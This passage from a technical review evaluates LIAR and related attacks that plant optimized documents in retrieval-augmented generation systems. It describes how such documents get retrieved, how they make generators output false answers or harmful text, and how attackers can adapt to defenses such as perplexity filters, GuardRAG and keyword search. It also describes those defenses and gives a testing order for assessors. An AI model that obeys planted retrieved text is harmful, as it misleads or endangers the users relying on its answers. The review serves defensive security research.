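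The inner product cannot be the whole explanation, because ANCE uses it too. With ANCE, the average score rose only from 698 to 719, which suggests that an attacker can do little to lengthen ANCE's vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some models allow this and others do not.

They also suggest that retrievers are easier to attack with queries unlike those they were trained on. The original Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO, and even pasting sample queries into a passage worked well against it. LIAR's results fit this, since the version trained on MS MARCO was most resistant on MS MARCO.

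ANCE's low success rate in the LIAR experiments is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who knows what users will ask. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted questions about a single subject, such as Harry Potter, one passage reached the top ten for every test question with both versions of Contriever. When they knew the exact query, their passage reached the top ten every time with ANCE as well.

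LIAR attempts the hardest case, in which the queries are unknown and varied. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this case on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. They optimized their planted passages on 25,000 sample queries and evaluated them on about 7,000 others. With 100 planted passages, their method reached the top ten for between 5% and 20% of queries on most retrievers. The method of Zhong and colleagues, which LIAR adopts for retrieval, stayed below 6%. LIAR plants only five documents, and they need to reach the top five, so against most retrievers other than Contriever it would probably fail at the retrieval stage for most general queries.

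A system is easier to attack when its questions concern one subject. In that case, ten passages were enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the queries on six of the nine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif then reused such passages against OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's own files. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books, hid ten passages criticizing Harry Potter in the first book, and asked 20 questions. The retriever returned a planted passage for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. Without optimized text, the retriever returned the same criticism for 5% of the questions, and no answers changed. For a company help desk, where most questions concern a few products, these results are more relevant than the figures for general queries.

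Another problem is that an optimizer works with tokens, but an attacker has to upload text, which a retriever may split into different tokens from the optimized ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif give this as the main reason why Zhong and colleagues' method performed poorly in their tests. Against Contriever, the method got a passage into the top ten for only 49% of known queries, while simply copying the query into the passage did so for 96%. Tan and colleagues do not report whether they converted their documents to text and back. If they inserted the tokens directly, their retrieval rates are higher than a real attack would achieve.

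### A re-test with known questions

When Wang and colleagues introduced Joint-GCG, they re-tested LIAR on an easier task than its designers had used. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they planted one document containing the question, a false passage written by a language model, and 32 optimized tokens. The goal was to produce a specific wrong answer to a factual question, and they counted the attack as successful whenever the output contained that answer. The attacker knew the questions and had full access to the retriever and the generator.

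Each cell below gives two success rates, the first with Llama 3 8B and the second with Qwen2 7B. Both are open models from 2024. "Generator only" means that Wang and colleagues optimized the tokens against the generator but not the retriever.

| Retriever and dataset | No optimization | Generator only | LIAR | Joint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 51%, 49% | 90%, 91% | 89%, 95% | 94%, 96% |
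| Contriever, Natural Questions | 50%, 34% | 72%, 70% | 89%, 86% | 92%, 95% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 59%, 60% | 90%, 97% | 92%, 98% | 97%, 99% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 31%, 27% | 68%, 67% | 84%, 92% | 87%, 92% |
| BGE, Natural Questions | 39%, 31% | 93%, 97% | 89%, 93% | 93%, 98% |
| BGE, HotpotQA | 46%, 46% | 98%, 99% | 94%, 96% | 99%, 99% |

The plain false passage, without optimization, worked on about 25% to 60% of the questions. With Contriever as the retriever, LIAR's optimization succeeded on 68% to 92% of the questions where the plain passage had failed.

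With BGE as the retriever, optimizing for the generator alone beat LIAR on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. BGE returned the generator-only documents at least 96% of the time on those datasets, so LIAR spent half its tokens and steps on retrieval when there was little room to improve it. Attacking both stages helps when retrieval is uncertain, as on MS MARCO, where BGE returned only about 74% of the generator-only documents and LIAR did better.

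The "Contriever" in this re-test is the version trained on MS MARCO, against which LIAR succeeded about 15% to 50% of the time in the original experiments. In the re-test, it retrieved LIAR's documents for at least 93% of the questions. The generators and goals also differed, but much of the difference probably comes from including the user's question in the document. The re-test therefore confirms that LIAR's alternating search can improve a targeted attack, but not that it can control the answers to arbitrary queries.

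The success rate also depends on how outputs are scored. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) re-ran Joint-GCG on Natural Questions with one planted document per question and scored the same attack in two ways. The rate was 78.4% when scored by matching the text of the false answer, but 62.8% when GPT-4 judged whether the output endorsed that answer. Text matching can count an output as a success even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it, so the rates in the table above may be too high.

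Transfer was weak even on this easier task. Wang and colleagues optimized LIAR documents for one open model and tested them on the other, using the BGE retriever and the MS MARCO dataset. Documents optimized for Qwen2 succeeded 41% of the time against Llama 3, and those optimized for Llama 3 succeeded 35% of the time against Qwen2. These rates were only eight to ten percentage points above those for the false passage without optimization. Nearly all of the success against GPT-4o came from the false passage itself. Joint-GCG's optimization added about two points, and the earlier methods, including LIAR, added nothing noticeable.

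### Generators released since

All the generators in these tests of LIAR date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them. The success rates of 2.9% for Claude 3 Haiku and 29.4% for GPT-3.5 are therefore not a substitute for testing current models from the same companies.

No published work appears to test LIAR on a generator from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite LIAR but do not include it among the 13 attacks in their benchmark. The comparison in *ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, covers four other attacks. Qian did not re-test LIAR and used generators that were already old, such as LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

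The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the closest evidence. They ran their attacks on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though Claude was markedly more resistant. These attacks aimed at false answers or needless refusals, so the results show that newer generators still rely on retrieved text. They don't show whether a compliance segment optimized on small open models could make a newer generator produce harmful text.

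Phantom, which also does not need the exact question, scored 0% on all five of the benchmark's standard datasets, and the retriever never returned its passages. Zhang and colleagues used Contriever with cosine similarity, which removes the advantage of long vectors and may partly explain this. They describe their reproduction as faithful, but its success rates were far lower than those Phantom's designers reported. LIAR's rates could be just as sensitive to a change of setup.

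## Which defenses were tested and how to test others

Tan and colleagues tried two defenses against LIAR, and neither lowered its success rate by more than about 13%. Most of what is known about stopping documents like LIAR's comes from tests on related attacks.

### Paraphrasing and duplicate filtering

| Defense | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 83.1% | 82.1% |
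| Duplicate text filtering | 76.0% | 73.5% |

Paraphrasing removed 4.0% of the successes on Natural Questions and 2.5% on MS MARCO. Duplicate filtering removed 12.2% and 12.8%.

Tan and colleagues do not say whether they paraphrased the queries or the documents, but the small drop suggests that they paraphrased the queries. Rewording a query should do little, because LIAR's documents are not written for any particular query. Rewording a document should weaken the attack much more, because it replaces the optimized tokens that get the document retrieved and make the language model follow it.

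In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to paraphrase documents before retrieval. This worked well against optimized passages but not against fluent ones, so the weak result in the LIAR paper is not a reason to dismiss paraphrasing documents. However, a model would have to paraphrase everything that enters the knowledge base, and it might follow the planted instruction while doing so.

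The result for duplicate filtering is harder to explain. LIAR optimizes a separate document for each cluster of sample queries, so no two should be identical, and a filter for exact copies should remove none. A looser filter could have matched documents that share an instruction segment. In a separate test, planting two documents instead of five gave a success rate of about 75%, close to the rates with the filter on, so the filter may have left about two of the five. If the filter did match shared instruction segments, an attacker could get around it by wording the instruction differently in each document.

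The paper does not report side effects of either defense, such as honest documents removed or correct answers lost. It also does not treat the choice of retriever as a defense, although replacing Contriever with ANCE lowered the attack's success rate far more than either defense did. It mentions adversarial training and anomaly detection only as future work.

### Perplexity filtering

The most surprising omission is a perplexity filter, since both of the documents printed in the paper are visibly garbled. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

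$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects documents whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

The nearest evidence comes from Joint-GCG, a later attack by Wang and colleagues. Its documents had noticeably higher perplexity than real MS MARCO texts, even though each contained only 32 optimized tokens alongside a normal question and a fluent false passage. By default, a LIAR document has two 30-token optimized segments around a single sentence, so it should be easier to detect.

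That holds only for an attacker who ignores the filter. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that rejected replacement tokens if they pushed the document's perplexity above the normal range. It still succeeded 73% of the time, with Contriever as the retriever and Qwen2 as the generator. The same documents without optimization succeeded 49% of the time according to the results table, or 54% according to the text.

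The 73% probably overstates what LIAR could achieve under the same constraint. About two thirds of it comes from the false passage, which is already fluent. LIAR has no comparable source of success when the goal is harmful text, since its success rate without the compliance segment was zero.

The perplexity of attack passages also varies with the retriever they target. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured it with GPT-2, an older language model, for passages aimed at Natural Questions. Documents without planted text averaged 143. Those with HotFlip tokens averaged 989 when the target was Contriever and 5,726 for ANCE, but only 113 for Multilingual E5, a newer retriever. A threshold that catches every attack on ANCE could miss most of those on E5.

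### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM makes small random changes to the text that the generator receives. Optimized tokens tend to stop working when a few characters change, whereas a reader can still follow ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the input and measured the effect on Joint-GCG, using MS MARCO:

| Retriever and generator | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with SmoothLLM | False passage alone, undefended | Correct answers without an attack |
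|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 | 94% | 53% | 51% | 77% → 72% |
| Contriever, Qwen2 | 96% | 56% | 49% | 71% → 66% |
| BGE, Llama 3 | 87% | 47% | 31% | 87% → 85% |
| BGE, Qwen2 | 92% | 41% | 27% | 85% → 82% |

SmoothLLM may work better than Wang and colleagues imply when they call the attack "alarmingly potent" even under this defense. With Contriever, it reduced the attack's success almost to that of the false passage without optimized tokens (fourth column), so it seems to have canceled most of what the optimization had added. With BGE, it canceled about three quarters of that gain.

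LIAR's compliance segment consists entirely of optimized tokens, so SmoothLLM might work better against it than against Joint-GCG. However, Wang and colleagues used LIAR only as a comparison, without any defense in place, and they did not adapt their own attack to SmoothLLM.

### Filtering at the retrieval stage

Most defenses published since then were designed for other kinds of attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers work up to April 2026, classes LIAR with the attacks whose targets are not known in advance. Such attacks account for 31 of the survey's 64 attack papers, but only 2 of its 56 defense papers address them.

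The two defenses of Pathmanathan and colleagues at least cover passages optimized with HotFlip, which LIAR uses for its retrieval segment. RAGPart cuts each document into, for example, five fragments, and the retriever turns each fragment into a vector. RAGPart then averages the vectors of every set of three fragments, which gives ten versions of the document. The system searches each version of the collection separately and keeps the documents that appear most often in the ten result lists. Fragments of a legitimate document tend to have similar vectors, so averaging changes them little, but it dilutes the effect of a planted fragment.

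RAGMask retrieves more documents than the system needs, then hides short stretches of each document one at a time and recalculates the document's score. If hiding a stretch makes the score drop sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the documents again.

On Natural Questions, with HotFlip passages, the results were:

| Retriever | Planted text retrieved: no defense / RAGPart / RAGMask | Relevant document retrieved, no attack: no defense / RAGPart / RAGMask |
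|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 87% / 0% / 7% | 78% / 54% / 69% |
| ANCE | 61% / 1% / 4% | 55% / 18% / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 18% / 0% / 1% | 94% / 76% / 80% |
| GTE Large | 10% / 0% / 1% | 69% / 49% / 59% |

Both defenses stop nearly all the planted text, but with ANCE, RAGPart failed on two thirds of the searches that would otherwise have found a relevant document. RAGMask's results are hard to compare because the tables list a mask length of 1 for the clean queries and 10 for the attacks, so its small loss on clean queries and its strong protection may come from different settings.

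Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test LIAR. Their attacker knew the query and added tokens to an otherwise ordinary document, so most of the fragments stayed clean. Their own analysis shows why this matters. With $N$ fragments, of which $n_p$ are poisoned, and sets of $k$ fragments, they expect RAGPart to hold if

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \binom{n_p}{j}\binom{N-n_p}{k-j} < \frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{k}$$

The left side counts the sets with at least two poisoned fragments, assuming that averaging neutralizes a single one. With five fragments in sets of three, two poisoned fragments corrupt 3 of the 10 sets and the condition holds, but three poisoned fragments corrupt 7 and it fails. LIAR's retrieval segment makes up over 40% of a default document, so it would extend into three of the five fragments. RAGPart might still stop the attack, but this analysis doesn't guarantee that.

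They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the defense. They argue that adapting would be difficult because it would require unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce. Such vectors are not hard to produce with Contriever, where HotFlip passages already have vectors about five times as long as those of ordinary documents. They are easy to spot, however, so checking vector lengths is an extra defense that takes little compute and works for any retriever that does not scale all vectors to the same length.

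### Filtering groups of similar documents

*GuardRAG* (Linghui Jiao, not the Yang Jiao of PR-Attack, with Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved documents with one another. Planted documents that all support the same false answer tend to resemble each other more than honest ones do. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-copies, and groups the rest by similarity. Among groups of three or more documents, it removes the group with the highest combined score for relevance to the query, size, and similarity among its documents.

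The tests covered two attacks that use optimized text, each planting five passages per question. Against the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the average attack success rate across six generators was 6% on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions and 16% on MS MARCO. Against POISONCRAFT, which adds an optimized suffix, the average was below 5% on all three datasets.

Jiao and colleagues also built an attack that adapts to GuardRAG. The attacker writes 15 candidate passages and uses feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that are spread out but still retrievable. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% with no defense. GuardRAG also removed legitimate documents that paraphrased one another, because it treated them as a suspicious group. With no attack, this lowered the share of correct answers from 90% to 72%.

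GuardRAG was not tested against LIAR, which may evade it even though it wasn't designed to. Each LIAR document targets a different cluster of queries, so a given query might retrieve only one or two of them, and GuardRAG never removes a group smaller than three. But LIAR's documents may share an instruction, which could be enough for GuardRAG to group them when several are retrieved together.

### Adding keyword search

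A third approach is to combine vector search with keyword search, which many systems already do to improve their results. A LIAR document cannot contain the words of every possible question, so it should score badly on keywords. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query and adds them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{vector score} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{keyword score}$$

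The attack used a pair of documents optimized for a known query. On a collection of computer security questions and answers, both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 trials with vector search alone and in none with the combined search. When the documents were also optimized for keywords, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials, although on a smaller collection.

A second experiment, on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, is more worrying for defense against LIAR. The system retrieved both planted documents in all 25 trials, with or without keyword search. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for at least 92% of ordinary queries on average, which would expose them, but LIAR is meant to make its documents appear for unrelated queries.

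The scaling can also help the attacker when the retriever uses inner products, although Thornton used cosine similarity. Suppose the best honest document has a vector score of 1 and a planted document with a long vector has a score of 3. Scaling turns these into 0.33 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the planted document gets 0.7 without matching a single keyword, while the honest one gets 0.53 even with a perfect keyword score. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the honest document gets 0.8 and the planted one gets 0.3. Anyone relying on keyword search as a defense needs to check how the system weights it.

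### Why published detection rates may not carry over

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defenses against planted documents. In at least 8, the planted text contained the user's question word for word, because the released code for PoisonedRAG puts it there. In another 5, the planted text stood out for its length or repetition. A filter can do well on such tests by detecting signs of how the researchers built the text.

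To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by one published filter rose from 19% to 76%. LIAR's documents never contain the question, because the attacker does not know it. A high detection rate on PoisonedRAG is therefore weak evidence that a defense would detect LIAR. The criticism may also apply to GuardRAG, whose white-box PoisonedRAG passages start from the target question, so five passages with the same opening are bound to look alike.

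A second problem is how researchers report results. Many detectors give each document a suspicion score, and researchers commonly summarize performance with AUROC, the chance that a planted document scores higher than a legitimate one. A deployed filter also needs a threshold for flagging documents. When Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts to a normal length, their own detector still ranked documents well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its deployed threshold. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold they used.

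Some defenses also exclude LIAR's methods from their scope. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) exclude both gradient-based attacks and hidden instructions. They report an attack success rate of zero for a filter that regenerates the answer with each document left out in turn, which takes six generator runs per query instead of one.

### Controlling the sources

All these filters try to recognize a bad document from its text or its vector. The alternative is to control which sources can supply documents. After the AI Overviews incident in May 2024, Google limited satire and humor in the feature and reduced its use of user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. It also restricted AI Overviews for nonsensical queries.

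Limits like these work equally well against optimized text and fluent text. They also exclude some useful first-hand information, and they don't block other routes, such as the news article that caused the glue advice to reappear in June.

The operator of a private knowledge base can take more precautions than a web search engine. It can record who supplied each document, hold new material from outsiders for review, and delete everything from one source after an incident. Capping the number of documents from any one source in the prompt would also help, because LIAR plants five documents by default in a system that retrieves five. An attacker with several accounts could get around the cap. Researchers have paid little attention to such measures. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that begin by poisoning the knowledge base, but only 4 defense papers that focus on its integrity or on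 where documents come from.

### An order for testing

An assessor should run these tests on an isolated copy of the system, with its real retriever, generator and settings.

1. **Measure retrieval and obedience separately.** Record how often a planted document reaches the prompt. Then put the document into the prompt directly and record how often the generator obeys it. A low overall success rate can hide a generator that obeys nearly every planted document it receives, as LIAR's ablation showed. Test a harmless instruction, such as adding a made-up brand name, as well as one that the model should refuse.

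2. **Measure false alarms before counting catches.** Run the defense on normal queries with nothing planted, at the threshold that the live system will use. Include subjects on which many honest documents agree, such as company policies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, found that their detector raised a false alarm on 13% of normal queries, but on 39% when several honest documents supported the same answer. Even at 13%, a system that handles 10,000 queries a day would raise 1,300 false alarms.

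3. **Repeat the attack with knowledge of the defense.** Keep perplexity within the normal range if the system filters on it, spread the documents out if it looks for groups, and add likely keywords if it uses keyword search. Give the optimizer enough time as well. When Pathmanathan and colleagues raised the number of HotFlip iterations from 30 to 100, success against an undefended Multilingual E5 went from 16% to 90%. A short test would have made that retriever look safe.

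4. **Plant fluent false text.** This needs no optimization, and a perplexity filter will probably miss it. Kumar and Sahaym found that a GPT-2 perplexity threshold missed every one of PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, with or without the question in front. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their defenses cannot stop a false statement that is on topic, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France, because the retriever is right to consider it relevant. If the false answer gets through, the operator has to rely on control of sources, or on checking the answer against documents that outsiders cannot edit.
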